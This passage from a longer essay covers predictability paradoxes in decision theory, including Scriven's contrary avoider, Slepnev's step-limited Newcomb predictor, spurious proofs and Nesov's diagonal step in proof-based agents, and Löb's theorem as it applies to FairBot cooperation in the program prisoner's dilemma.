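| 100 | 50 | 60 | 110 | Only the predictor finishes, and its forecast is right |
| 50 | 100 | 110 | 60 | Only the avoider finishes, and the predictor has to guess |
| 100 | 105 | 115 | 110 | Neither finishes, and both have to guess |

In the first row the avoider is as contrary as ever, but he reaches his deadline without knowing what to contradict.

For any given avoider, some budget is enough for the predictor, and the same is true for the avoider against any given predictor. If the avoider has 1,000 steps, 1,010 will do for the predictor, and 1,020 will then do for the avoider. It doesn't follow that both can have enough against each other at once, but summing this up in ordinary language as "both can do enough" makes that mistake easy. Lewis and Richardson compare this to an arms race, in which each country may be able to build enough weapons to feel secure against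 its rival's present stock, even if no pair of stocks would make both feel secure.

Cleverer methods can't make the premise true if both parties are perfectly reliable calculators. Suppose each had a shortcut that needed only half the other's steps plus 10. Budgets of 20 steps each would then be enough for both. The predictor would reach a correct forecast, and the avoider would work out that forecast and falsify it. This is a contradiction, so they can't both have such shortcuts. Lewis and Richardson argue more bluntly that the premise leads to Scriven's conclusion, which is a good reason to reject it. Someone who already doubts that people are predictable might object that this begs the question. The objection has less force for programs that predict by simulation, because two such runs can't each contain the other, regardless of whether humans are free.

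Lewis and Richardson grant part of Scriven's conclusion, that for every possible predictor there is some possible avoider whom it can't predict. Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that there is a single avoider whom no possible predictor could predict. The diagonal argument also shows only that each predictor fails on some avoider, who may be different for different predictors.

### An avoider who can wait

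Scriven could try to reach his stronger conclusion by removing the avoider's limit. An unlimited avoider postpones his choice until he has either duplicated the forecast or learned that the predictor can't finish. If the predictor has a million steps, the avoider uses a million and ten, and he can exceed any other finite number in the same way. No finite number of steps is therefore enough to predict him, and Lewis and Richardson agree that such an avoider would be unpredictable in principle.

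Lewis and Richardson allow an avoider any finite limit on his calculation, however high, but they deny that an unlimited avoider is possible, even in principle. If an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor. If one of them finished calculating, the other could finish too, because it would have only a finite amount of calculation to match. But they can't both finish unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all. So neither would ever finish, and an unlimited avoider would have to be capable of endless calculation.

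This answer may be too strict. If the predictor stops after a million steps, the patient avoider also stops after finitely many. His calculation is endless only if the predictor is equally patient. He is dangerous because he has no deadline, and the rules for a game between programs can easily omit one. Scriven's own avoider did have a deadline, as Lewis and Richardson note, so only his speed could have been unlimited.

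### Going back and forth

Rummens and Cuypers reject the idea that the paradox has to do with limits on calculation. They attribute it to Lewis and Richardson and to the statistician I. J. Good, whose 1971 note was titled *Free Will and Speed of Computation*. They think these writers have in mind an exchange like this. The predictor writes 0, and the other party decides on 1. The predictor then makes a second, secret forecast of 1, which would be correct. If the other party discovers it, he switches to 0, which calls for a third forecast, and so on until the time of action, so that whoever calculates faster wins.

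They examine this exchange under three assumptions about speed. If each move takes a finite time, the winner depends on the machines. Rummens and Cuypers concede that there is then no single action that every possible predictor would get wrong. But for any given predictor one can still stipulate a faster opponent, and one failure per predictor is enough to show that no embedded predictor can forecast everything. Lewis and Richardson had already granted this, so on this assumption the two pairs don't really disagree.

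Now suppose both parties calculate infinitely fast. The forecasts then alternate between 0 and 1 forever. This is the equation P = not-P again, as a sequence in time, and the predictor has to fall back on its default, which is false.

Finally, if the predictor calculates infinitely fast and its opponent only finitely fast, the predictor does win. Rummens and Cuypers object that this assumption is arbitrary and that the win means little, because the predictor succeeds by waiting until its opponent no longer has time to react. If the opponent is very fast, the predictor has to wait until an instant before the action, and a forecast made that late hardly counts as a forecast.

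Their remedy is to set the forecast well before the action. The predictor must write down its answer at noon, say, and can't revise it before the other party acts at one o'clock. The other party reads the answer and has an hour to react by doing the opposite. This works at any speed, so they conclude that the paradox doesn't depend on calculation.

### Working out the forecast or being told it

The remedy works against a predictor that has to reveal its forecast, but it doesn't help an avoider who has to work the forecast out himself. Suppose the predictor uses a billion steps to fill in the slip and seals it in an envelope at noon, and the avoider can manage only a million steps before one o'clock. He can't work out the forecast in that hour, so he doesn't know what to contradict, and he chooses as the predictor forecast.

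Rummens and Cuypers argue that this difference in design doesn't change the structure of the paradox, because in both versions the action depends on the forecast through the rule A = not-P. But in Scriven's version the rule applies only if the avoider can calculate P from the same initial conditions that the predictor used. Their argument therefore assumes that the avoider can do this however much computing power the predictor has, which Lewis and Richardson dispute.

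Requirement functions also show why calculation stops mattering once the avoider sees the forecast. Suppose he needs 10 steps to read the slip and reverse it, whether the predictor used a hundred steps or a trillion. His requirement then no longer grows with the predictor's budget. A predictor that needs the avoider's steps plus 10 needs 20, so with budgets of 20 and 10 both parties finish, which no pair of budgets allowed before. The predictor correctly calculates that the avoider will do 1 if the slip reads 0, and 0 if it reads 1. But this leaves the predictor with no true forecast to write, and further calculation would only produce the same result.

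So Lewis and Richardson are right about an avoider who has to compute the forecast, and Rummens and Cuypers are right about one who reads it. Ismael (2019) draws the same distinction in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*. She observes that Scriven's simulating avoider raises questions about speed, but that only causal order matters if the predictor must reveal its forecast. The forecast comes before the device's response and helps cause it, so no amount of computing power lets the predictor get ahead of the device.

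In Newcomb's problem, the contradiction therefore rules out some predictors but not others. Readers who wrote to Gardner that the predictor can't exist were right only if they were assuming a chooser who can find out what the predictor said.

### Is something else missing?

Ismael also asks why a predictor with perfect knowledge of the past couldn't defeat the device. She answers that no predictor inside the universe could have the knowledge it needs. A list of past events doesn't settle what happens next unless one adds that the list is complete, because some further object might always interfere. A being inside the universe could collect facts forever and never be in a position to say that its list was complete.

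Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022) sorts such explanations into those that deny the predictor could know the complete state of the world, those that deny it could calculate the consequences, and those that deny it could know the laws. Dorst favors the third kind. On his view, laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens, and a predictor with a contrary device in its future can't yet know them. He also finds the distinction between embedded and external predictors insufficient. The paradox arises only if the predictor is embedded, but that doesn't explain why an embedded predictor and a contrary device can't both do what they are supposed to do.

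These may be good explanations in physics, but they don't explain the program version. There the predictor can have the complete source code, the rules of the machine and enough steps to finish. It lacks nothing on Dorst's list and still can't announce a true forecast to a program that reverses it. The other half of Ismael's account applies better to programs. The initial data determine the action only through the forecast, so the predictor would have to know what it will announce before it can work out what to announce. She adds that the same dependence can help a predictor. An oracle asked what answer it is about to display will be right whatever it displays.

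Takács draws a much stronger conclusion in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. She argues that once the other party learns about the predictor, the two form a single system, so the predictor has to predict itself, which she considers logically impossible. But the default rule is a counterexample to the general claim that a predictor cannot predict itself. A predictor that writes 0 whenever it finds no solution can correctly predict that it will write 0. Its only failure is that the slip doesn't match the action. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024), by contrast, denies that the paradox implies anything about whether deterministic systems are predictable.

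In a related proposal, Victor Gijsbers traces every case of the paradox of predictability to undecidability, the kind of limit that the halting problem illustrates. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, answers that in some clear cases everyone can work out what will happen. He also points out that if a predictor correctly computes that the action will be 1, its memory already holds a correct forecast, and storing that forecast is a physical event inside the universe. The predictor just can't reveal the forecast without making it false. So being embedded in the universe is not enough to prevent a correct forecast, even of a contrary agent.

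Keeping a forecast private is hard, though. Rummens points out that a predictor who secretly uses what it knows may reveal it through its dealings with the other party. Newcomb's predictor has to use its forecast to decide whether to fill the box. If the box is transparent, using the forecast reveals it, and having a correct forecast stored in memory is no help. An opaque box keeps the forecast secret only if the agent has no other way to learn what is inside, and weighing the box may reveal as much as seeing into it.

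Newcomb's predictor also can't decline to answer, because the box is either full or empty when the agent chooses. A predictor that has run out of steps has still in effect made a guess. Scriven's predictor could perhaps have said nothing, while Lewis and Richardson say that a predictor who can't finish is left with a blind guess. If the predictor is a program without randomness, its guess follows from a fixed rule, and an agent with enough steps left can compute the guess and choose against it too.

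## A predictor with a step limit and a default answer

A predictor that runs out of steps still leaves the box either full or empty, so the rules may as well state which. Vladimir Slepnev's limited predictor problem (2012) does this. The predictor simulates the agent for N steps and forecasts whatever the agent returns in that time. If the agent hasn't finished after N steps, the predictor forecasts two-boxing and leaves the second box empty. As a program, the problem looks like this:

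```
def predictor():
    answer = run(agent, N)
    return 2 if answer is None else answer

def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

`run(agent, N)` runs the first N steps of the agent's program and returns the agent's answer, or `None` if the agent is still running. The call to `agent()` in the last line has no step limit.

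### One outcome for every agent that halts

The predictor now always finishes, because simulating N steps takes a finite time whatever the agent's code contains. If the agent halts too, it returns 1 or 2, and the last line of the program computes a payoff. There are four cases:

| | Agent finishes within N steps | Agent finishes later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the second box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
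| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

For agents that finish within N steps, the forecast is always right, because the simulation goes through the same steps as the real run. For slower agents, the forecast is always two-boxing, which is right for slow two-boxers but wrong for slow one-boxers, who get an empty box.

No agent gets $1,001,000. To do so, an agent would have to take both boxes after a forecast of one-boxing, but the predictor makes that forecast only when the simulated agent has already returned 1. The predictor's only possible mistake is therefore to forecast two-boxing for an agent that one-boxes, which costs the agent money.

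An agent that never halts still has no payoff. The predictor leaves its box empty, but the agent never takes anything. Fixing this requires a separate rule that sets a deadline for the agent.

The step limit blocks a trick a reader proposed in a comment on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*. The chooser picks a computer program at random, runs it, and takes one box if it halts and both if it doesn't. The reader reasoned that a simulating predictor would hang if the program ran forever, so a chooser who finds the boxes ready can infer that the program halts. With a step limit, the boxes are ready in either case, so the chooser can't infer from them whether the program halts.

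If the boxes are transparent, however, a rebel needs only a few steps to look into the box and contradict the forecast. The rules would still have to specify what the simulated agent sees.

### Why running the predictor takes too long

The contrary agent described earlier runs the predictor on its own code and returns the opposite of the forecast. Against an unlimited simulator, it never finished. Here is what happens to it now:

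1. The predictor starts simulating the contrary agent.
2. The simulated agent starts running the predictor, which means simulating N steps of another copy of itself.
3. Simulating N steps takes at least N steps, and the simulated agent has already used a few to get started. When its N steps are up, it is still on its first line.
4. The predictor stops, forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
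5. The real agent has no step limit, so it runs the predictor to the end, finds that the forecast is two-boxing, and returns 1.

The agent has proved the forecast wrong, but only by taking more than N steps, and it gets $0. The chain of simulations now ends, because every simulated copy stops when the outermost simulation runs out of steps.

An agent can't find the forecast and contradict it within N steps, however clever a shortcut it uses. If it took what it had found and returned the opposite within N steps, the simulation would also reach that opposite answer and the predictor would forecast it, so what the agent had found wasn't the forecast. An agent that decides within N steps can know the forecast only if it then does what the predictor forecast.

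The predictor needs computing time to be this exact. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd studies "deciders", programs that must answer yes or no within T steps. *Free agency and determinism* (2021), summarizing Lloyd's argument, explains that one program can predict all of them. But Lloyd shows that any general method for predicting them must sometimes take longer than T steps. If it never did, a decider built like the contrary agent could make its prediction wrong.

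A predictor that is exact for every agent up to N steps therefore sometimes needs more than N steps itself. Since it has to fill the box before the agent chooses, it needs a faster machine or a head start. Neal gives the predictor both in his version with a human chooser. The predictor scans the chooser's brain, simulates the deliberation faster than real time, and sets up the boxes before the chooser enters the room to think. A simulation running a hundred times faster than the brain would simulate an hour of thought in 36 seconds.

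Neal also insists that the chooser have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking might influence the forecast. He criticizes a 1998 version by Schmidt that allows only one minute, pointing out that Schmidt clearly took longer than that to write the paper. In the limited predictor problem, the agent may think for as long as it likes, but it can't get the million if it takes more than N steps.

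### What a general reasoner has to find out

The program `return 1` solves the limited predictor problem almost instantly, but only because its programmer had already worked out the answer. The same program would do badly if someone had tossed a coin to decide whether to fill the second box, since taking both boxes would then always pay $1,000 more.

Slepnev was interested in a more general agent that, like his earlier proof-searching agent, works out what to do from the world program's source code. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, such an agent could search for as long as it needed. Here every step of the search counts towards N, so one-boxing is worth a million only if the agent decides on it within the limit.

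No such agent can succeed when N is tiny, because reading the problem takes some time. A reasonable goal is an agent that succeeds for every N above some bound. Slepnev at first thought he could write one, but then found an obstacle.

Philosophers have paid little attention to this side of Newcomb's problem. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) notes that a system that knows its own algorithm and inputs may still have to run the algorithm to find out its decision. It adds that nobody has yet analyzed what computational complexity theory, the study of how many steps problems take, implies for the paradox. Slepnev's results, which were eight years old by then, at least begin that analysis.

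### With an oracle, thinking costs almost nothing

Slepnev first gave the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether any given program halts. The agent can also use the oracle to find out whether a statement has a proof. It can write a program that goes through all possible proofs one by one and halts when it finds a proof of the statement, then use the oracle to determine whether this program halts.

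The agent asks the oracle which of four conceivable payoffs follows from each of its two acts, which takes eight questions. Before those, it asks two others to guard against misleading proofs about acts it won't take. Each of the ten questions counts as a single step. Writing the questions down takes longer than asking them, but the whole run might still take only a few thousand steps.

The predictor in this version can also consult the oracle, so it can simulate the agent's run exactly. If N is larger than the agent's maximum running time, there is a proof that the simulation finishes, that the forecast therefore matches the act, and that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. The length of this proof doesn't matter, because the oracle reports on it instantly. The agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

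Nobody can build a halting oracle, so this isn't a practical solution. It does show that the agent's reasoning is sound and that the only difficulty is how long the reasoning takes.

### When the step limit is a random number

An agent without an oracle has to search for the proof on its own. The obvious method is exhaustive search, which tries every string of symbols in order of length until one is a valid proof. Slepnev found that this fails for most values of N, however large.

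It fails when N is algorithmically random, which means roughly that no description of N is shorter than N written out in full. *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (Milovanov, 2026) formally defines a string as random if its shortest description is at least as long as the string. The number 10^300 isn't random, because those six characters describe a number with 301 digits. A 300-digit number chosen by rolling a ten-sided die is almost certainly random, or very nearly so. There are so few short descriptions that at most about one in 800 numbers of a given length can have a description three or more digits shorter than the number.

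To see why this defeats the search, write everything in decimal digits, including the proofs, and let N be a random number with 300 digits:

1. The predictor's source code has to define N. Since N has no shorter description, this takes about 300 digits.
2. A proof about the world program has to quote that program, so the proof is longer than 300 digits.
3. An exhaustive search tries all the shorter strings first. There are 10^300 strings with exactly 300 digits, so the search takes more than 10^300 steps.
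4. N has only 300 digits, so it is less than 10^300. The predictor gives up before the agent finds the proof.

A higher limit doesn't help. If N has ten more digits, the predictor waits about ten billion times as long, but the proof is also ten digits longer, so the search takes ten billion times as long. In general, the length of the proof grows with the logarithm of N, and the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so the search still takes N steps or more.

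(The definition of randomness allows for a constant, which depends on the programming language, so the 300 digits in the first step could be a few less. A real proof contains much more than the digits of N, which more than makes up for this.)

By the time such an agent finishes searching, the box is empty, so one-boxing is no longer the right answer and the agent does best by taking both boxes for $1,000.

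### An agent that times itself

Slepnev's final agent has no oracle but can succeed if N is very large and has a short definition. He adapted it from the agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits*. In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent judges an act by what follows if its algorithm outputs that act. The original agent searches for payoff proofs in order of length. Once it has found the proofs it needs, at length L, it keeps searching up to length 10^L to guard against misleading proofs, then returns the best act.

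For the limited predictor problem, Slepnev added the agent's own running time. Let g(L) be a number of steps within which the agent is sure to finish if it finds its proofs at length L. Instead of proving "if I return 1, the payoff is $1,000,000", the agent proves "if I return 1 in fewer than g(L) steps, the payoff is $1,000,000". The proof is short if N is greater than g(L):

1. Assume that the agent returns 1 in fewer than g(L) steps.
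2. By their definitions, g(L) is less than N.
3. So the simulation finishes in time, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing.
4. So the second box contains $1,000,000, and the agent gets it.

The same argument shows that returning 2 in fewer than g(L) steps pays $1,000. The agent compares the two payoffs and returns 1. Because of the way its programmer chose g, it does this in fewer than g(L) steps, so the assumption in the first line is true.

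With the assumption about time, the agent doesn't have to prove how long it will run. The most direct proof would write out the contents of the machine's memory after every step. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* explains how quickly such a proof grows with the running time. The proof would be longer than the run it describes, so the agent could never find it in time. A general argument might be much shorter, but it would have to show that the agent will soon find the proof it is looking for, which is hard for the agent to prove about itself.

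The explicit assumption may not be necessary. One reader objected that if the agent does stop in time, the statement is true even without the assumption. Slepnev conceded that the agent might also find a proof of the plain statement, but he wasn't sure. The reader came to agree that a short proof wasn't obvious, since an agent may be able to prove something without being able to prove that it will find the proof.

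The agent gets the million if N is greater than g(L). The extra search goes up to proofs of length 10^L, and there are about 10^(10^L) strings of that length, so g(L) is roughly 10^(10^L), which is doubly exponential in L. Slepnev's example of a large enough N is one that the predictor's code defines with triple exponentials. One such number, 10^(10^(10^4)), takes only about a dozen characters to write, and it is greater than g(L) if the proof is shorter than 10,000 symbols.

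This N has about 10^10,000 digits, so no physical computer could write it down in full, let alone simulate that many steps. The result shows that a general reasoner can succeed in principle, but it is far from a usable design.

Much of this extravagance comes from the extra search. Readers discussing *A model of UDT without proof limits* asked why the agent couldn't search only one symbol further, to length L + 1. They were told that this should work in practice, and that the wider margin mostly provides reassurance and makes it easier to prove things about the agent. If that is also true in the limited predictor problem, g(L) is only about 10^(L+1). A proof of 10,000 symbols would then suffice for N = 10^100,000, which is far too small for the agent with the wider margin. The agent would still fail if N were random, since the proof would have to contain all of N's digits.

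### Problems where deciding earlier never hurts

Ordinary proof-searching agents work out how the payoff depends on the act. Slepnev's agent also works out how the payoff depends on its running time, and then chooses both the act and the running time. He compares this to a quine, a program that prints its own source code without reading it from anywhere. If a program can contain a correct description of its own text, it can also correctly track how long it has been running. Slepnev thinks the idea extends to memory use and other properties, and that a clever enough program could decide to waste time or to run for an even number of steps.

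A simpler approach is enough for the limited predictor problem. It belongs to a class of problems in which the payoff depends only on the agent's answer and running time, and returning the same answer earlier never lowers it. One-boxing pays $1 million up to step N and nothing afterwards, while two-boxing pays $1,000 at any time. The agent therefore only needs to know that it will finish before some step, not exactly when. Slepnev's agent also handles the ordinary Newcomb problem, which belongs to the same class because its payoff doesn't depend on running time.

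Small changes can take a problem out of this class. If the predictor assumed one-boxing by default, an agent could get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes after step N, but only $1,000 by doing so earlier. A reward for stopping on an even-numbered step would have a similar effect, since an agent could lose it by stopping one step earlier. An upper bound on the running time isn't enough in such cases.

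### How much the failure depends on the search

The argument about random step limits is correct for an agent that tries every string in order of length. The proof has to contain the 300 digits of N, which this agent finds by trying every combination. But it already has those digits in the source code of the world program and could copy them.

An agent could exploit this by treating the text of the world program as given and searching only for the rest of the proof. Or it could replace N with a variable and look for a proof that works for every N above some bound. The particular digits of N don't matter, because the self-timing agent's proof requires only that N be greater than the agent's running time. If the rest of the proof takes 5,000 symbols, the search takes about 10^5,000 steps, plus the time to copy or compare the digits of N. Any N comfortably above that total would work, whether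 or not it is random.

This is only a sketch. The safeguards against misleading proofs would need reworking for this kind of search, and the agent would need to recognize which part of the world program is the step limit. That could be hard if the code obscured it. *A model of UDT without proof limits* warns of a similar weakness in its own agent. The argument that the agent chooses well relies on how the world program is written, and may fail if someone replaces the program with another that always returns the same value. Still, the sketch suggests that Slepnev's negative result applies to blind search, not to general reasoners as such. Even the improved agent needs an enormous N, and 10^5,000 steps is far beyond any computer. Practical theorem provers reduce the number of steps by extending the most promising partial proofs first, but they are not guaranteed to find the proof in time.

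Changing the search order can change the agent's answer as well as how soon the agent finds it, so a faster order isn't automatically better. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studied agents that have a halting oracle, omit the usual safeguard, and know the order in which they will ask their questions. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that such an agent takes both boxes if it first asks whether one-boxing pays $0 and whether two-boxing pays $1,000. If it starts by asking about the highest conceivable payoff for each act, it takes only one box.

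The agent can also avoid the failure by limiting its search for a proof. It can find the size of N in very few steps, so it can stop searching after, say, N/2 steps and return a fixed answer if it hasn't found a proof. If that answer is 1, the agent gets the million even when N is random, because the predictor simulates the whole run, including the fixed answer.

But this agent hasn't found out that one-boxing is best. It would have returned 1 in any problem that it couldn't solve within its budget, including those where taking both boxes pays more. With a default answer of 2, it would have collected only $1,000 here. Unless the agent has some partial evidence, the programmer has to choose the default answer before knowing which problem the agent will face.

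## Predicting by proof instead of simulation

In the limited predictor problem, the agent reasoned about the predictor's code, but the predictor ran the agent's. Suppose the predictor also searches for proofs up to a fixed length and gives a default answer if it finds none. Then neither program has to run the other, and both finish.

It is harder to work out what each program will have found by then, because each program's choice depends on what the other can prove about it. A program that knows its own code can also prove things about itself, which causes trouble even in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

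### A spurious proof in Newcomb's problem

A proof-based agent, such as Slepnev's, looks for proofs of the form "if I do a, the payoff is u" and takes the act with the highest payoff it has proved. Write A for what the agent returns and U for the payoff. The two statements that it can prove from the text of the Newcomb program alone are then:

- A = 1 → U = 1,000,000
- A = 2 → U = 1,000

In formal logic, the arrow means "if ... then", and such a statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. For example, "If 5 is even, then 5 is a million" counts as true. So if the agent returns 2, "A = 1 → U = 0" is also true.

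In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), Vladimir Nesov explains how this could lead the agent to choose badly. Suppose it first proves "A = 1 → U = 0" and "A = 2 → U = 1,000". The agent compares $0 with $1,000 and returns 2. Since it returns 2, "A = 1" is false, which makes "A = 1 → U = 0" true. Both statements it proved are true, but the agent gets almost a million dollars less than it could have.

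A proof of "A = 1 → U = 0" is spurious if it is valid only because the agent doesn't take the act. Nobody could derive this statement from the world program alone, so the proof has to go through the agent's own code, show that the agent will return 2, and conclude that anything follows from "A = 1". But the agent returns 2 only because it finds this proof. Such circular proofs do exist for some search orders, as Löb's theorem will show, so a sound proof system is not enough to protect the agent. Nesov says that the system must also be "natural" in some sense, so that the ordinary arguments about payoffs come first, but that isn't a precise requirement.

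The problem arises because the agent can prove what it will do. The record of its run would be such a proof, so one always exists. Its designer can only hope that the agent doesn't find one before it has chosen.

### The diagonal step

Nesov's remedy is for the agent to do the opposite of any prediction it finds of its own action. In this "diagonal step", as he calls it, the agent uses the contrary agent's trick against itself.

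The simplest form needs an oracle that instantly determines whether the proof system S proves a given statement. The agent first asks the oracle, for each act a, whether S proves "A ≠ a". If it does, the agent immediately performs a.

If S proved "A ≠ 1", the agent would return 1, and S would have proved something false. So a sound S cannot prove "A ≠ 1" or, for the same reason, "A ≠ 2". Having the rule in the agent's code is enough to prevent these proofs, so the agent never has to act on it.

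This also removes the spurious proof:

1. S proves "A = 1 → U = 1,000,000" from the text of the world program.
2. Suppose S also proved "A = 1 → U = 0".
3. U can't be both 1,000,000 and 0, so S could combine the two proofs into a proof of "A ≠ 1".
4. S has no proof of "A ≠ 1", so it doesn't prove "A = 1 → U = 0" either.

The same argument works for any other false payoff and for two-boxing. The only payoffs the agent finds are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so it takes one. Slepnev's oracle agent carried out this diagonal step in the limited predictor problem by asking its two extra questions first.

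The contrary agent discussed earlier made its predictor wrong. A sound proof search can't be wrong, so the diagonal step instead ensures that the search finds nothing. Nesov points out that an agent could use the same step against other programs too, if it can work out what they would conclude. A predictor that relies on proofs would then have to use its default.

### Guarding a limited search

Without an oracle, the agent must search for proofs one by one. It can't ensure that no proof of its choice exists, but it only needs to avoid finding one until it has chosen. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's designer can work out how long it must avoid finding one.

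Let L be the length of the longer of the two ordinary payoff proofs. Those proofs use only the text of `world()`, so the designer can find L without knowing anything about the agent. If the agent tries proofs in order of length, it will find both within some number of steps N. In the finite diagonal step, the agent first searches for proofs for N steps, and if it finds a prediction of its own act, it does something else. If S is sound, the agent therefore won't predict its choice within those N steps.

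But a spurious payoff statement might still turn up within N steps, because the prediction it depends on could have a slightly longer proof. Nesov therefore extends the guard to a larger number of steps, M:

1. Suppose the agent finds a spurious proof of "A = 1 → U = 0" within N steps. Its length is at most L.
2. The ordinary proof of "A = 1 → U = 1,000,000" also has length at most L.
3. Writing one after the other and adding a few lines gives a proof of "A ≠ 1" that is only slightly longer than 2L.
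4. Choose M large enough for the search to cover all proofs of that length. The agent then finds the proof of "A ≠ 1" during the diagonal step and returns 1.
5. S has now proved a false statement, which is impossible if S is sound. So there was no spurious proof of length L or less.

This protection takes much more computation. Suppose proofs are strings of decimal digits, L is 1,000, and joining two proofs takes 50 more digits. The ordinary search covers about 10^1,000 strings, and the guard covers about 10^2,050, more than the square of the first number.

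In the comments, a reader called endoself objected that raising the threshold might lengthen the proofs about the agent, because the threshold is part of the agent's code. Then L would go up, the threshold would have to go up again, and for some agents no threshold might ever be high enough. Nesov agreed that this could happen. In his example L doesn't depend on the threshold, but in general the designer needs a value of L that is still an upper bound after the designer uses it to set M.

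Whether such a value exists can depend on how M is written in the code. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff proofs refer to `agent()` by name without quoting its code, so M doesn't appear in them. If the payoff depended on the agent's running time, a proof might have to quote M. Written out in full, M has about 2L digits, so any proof that quotes it is longer than L, whatever L is. But if the code defines M as 10^2,050, quoting it adds only a few symbols to the proof, and a suitable L is easy to find. The objection therefore rules out some designs, but others can avoid it by defining M compactly.

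### Löb's theorem

An agent needs to be unable to predict its own action, but making every choice unpredictable to everyone would be harmful. Nesov observes that in the prisoner's dilemma, two agents can cooperate only if each can prove something about how the other will respond. The same theorem explains both how they can do this and why spurious proofs exist.

For a statement φ, let □φ be the sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when S has a proof of φ, and write S ⊢ φ for "S proves φ". If S is sound, "□φ → φ" is true for every φ, because whatever S proves is true. One might expect S to prove all these sentences about itself. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out for any system that includes Peano arithmetic:

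**If S ⊢ (□φ → φ), then S ⊢ φ.**

In words, S can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. It seems safe to say that if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true. But if S could prove that if-then statement, it could also prove the hypothesis, so S would prove something false if the hypothesis were false.

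The theorem can also be used to show that proofs exist. If φ would become true as a result of being proved, and S can prove that this is so, then S proves φ. The usual argument relies on a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Gödel's method gives a sentence ψ that S proves to be equivalent to "□ψ → φ". Roughly, ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ".
2. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then "□ψ → φ" has one too. A machine can check the proof of ψ, and the record of that check is a proof of □ψ. Putting these together gives a proof of φ. S can carry out this whole argument, so S ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
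3. We assumed that S ⊢ (□φ → φ). It follows that S ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
4. But "□ψ → φ" is equivalent to ψ, so S ⊢ ψ.
5. Since ψ now has a proof, S ⊢ □ψ. Together with step 3, this gives S ⊢ φ.

Benson-Tilsen's two-boxing agent shows how this produces a spurious proof that one-boxing pays $0. The agent has no diagonal step, and it first queries its oracle on whether one-boxing pays $0 and whether two-boxing pays $1,000. Let φ be "A = 1 → U = 0". If φ is provable, the agent gets two positive answers and returns 2, which makes φ vacuously true. This can be proved in S from the agent's code, so S ⊢ (□φ → φ), and by Löb's theorem S ⊢ φ.

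### Cooperation by proof

In a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code, each player is both an agent and a predictor. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

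It is hard to guess what two FairBots do against each other. If each finds a proof that the other will cooperate, both cooperate and the proofs are correct. If neither finds a proof, both defect, which seems just as consistent. Most people expect both to defect, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. Let φ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If φ has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so φ is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, □φ → φ, from FairBot's code. Löb's theorem then implies that Peano arithmetic proves φ, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Slepnev, who had proved it in an unpublished draft.

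This short version relies on both programs being the same, but they don't have to be. Suppose two people write FairBots separately. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first":

1. The second program cooperates if A is provable, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

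The two programs may use different programming languages, and even different formal systems if those have enough in common. CliqueBot, which uses an older method, cooperates only with an exact copy of its own source code, so two CliqueBots defect against each other if one contains an extra comment.

Predicting by proof can also guarantee exactly one consistent prediction. By a theorem of provability logic, this holds when each program's act depends on the other's only through what is provable. For two FairBots, the prediction is mutual cooperation. Without that condition, the rules "I do what you do" and "you do what I do" have two consistent predictions, and a rebel's rule has none. Barasz and colleagues mention an earlier approach to programs that respond to each other, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, which looked for fixed points and often found several or none.

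A program designed to defy predictions of its own choice still makes a definite choice. For example, a program might cooperate if it can prove that it will defect, and otherwise defect. If its proof system is sound, it can't find a proof that it will defect, because finding one would make it cooperate. It therefore defects, so the prediction "it will defect" is true, but the program's own proof system can't prove it.

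Later work has mostly built on this result. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem in the same way, in an appendix, to prove that FairBot cooperates with itself. Levine presents it as a proof of concept, because programs can be transparent to each other in a way that humans can't.

One weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

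PrudentBot has to look for the second proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because its search for a proof fails, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that a search through all its own proofs fails. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if Peano arithmetic proved that even one statement has no proof, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed it can't do.

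### Proofs up to a fixed length

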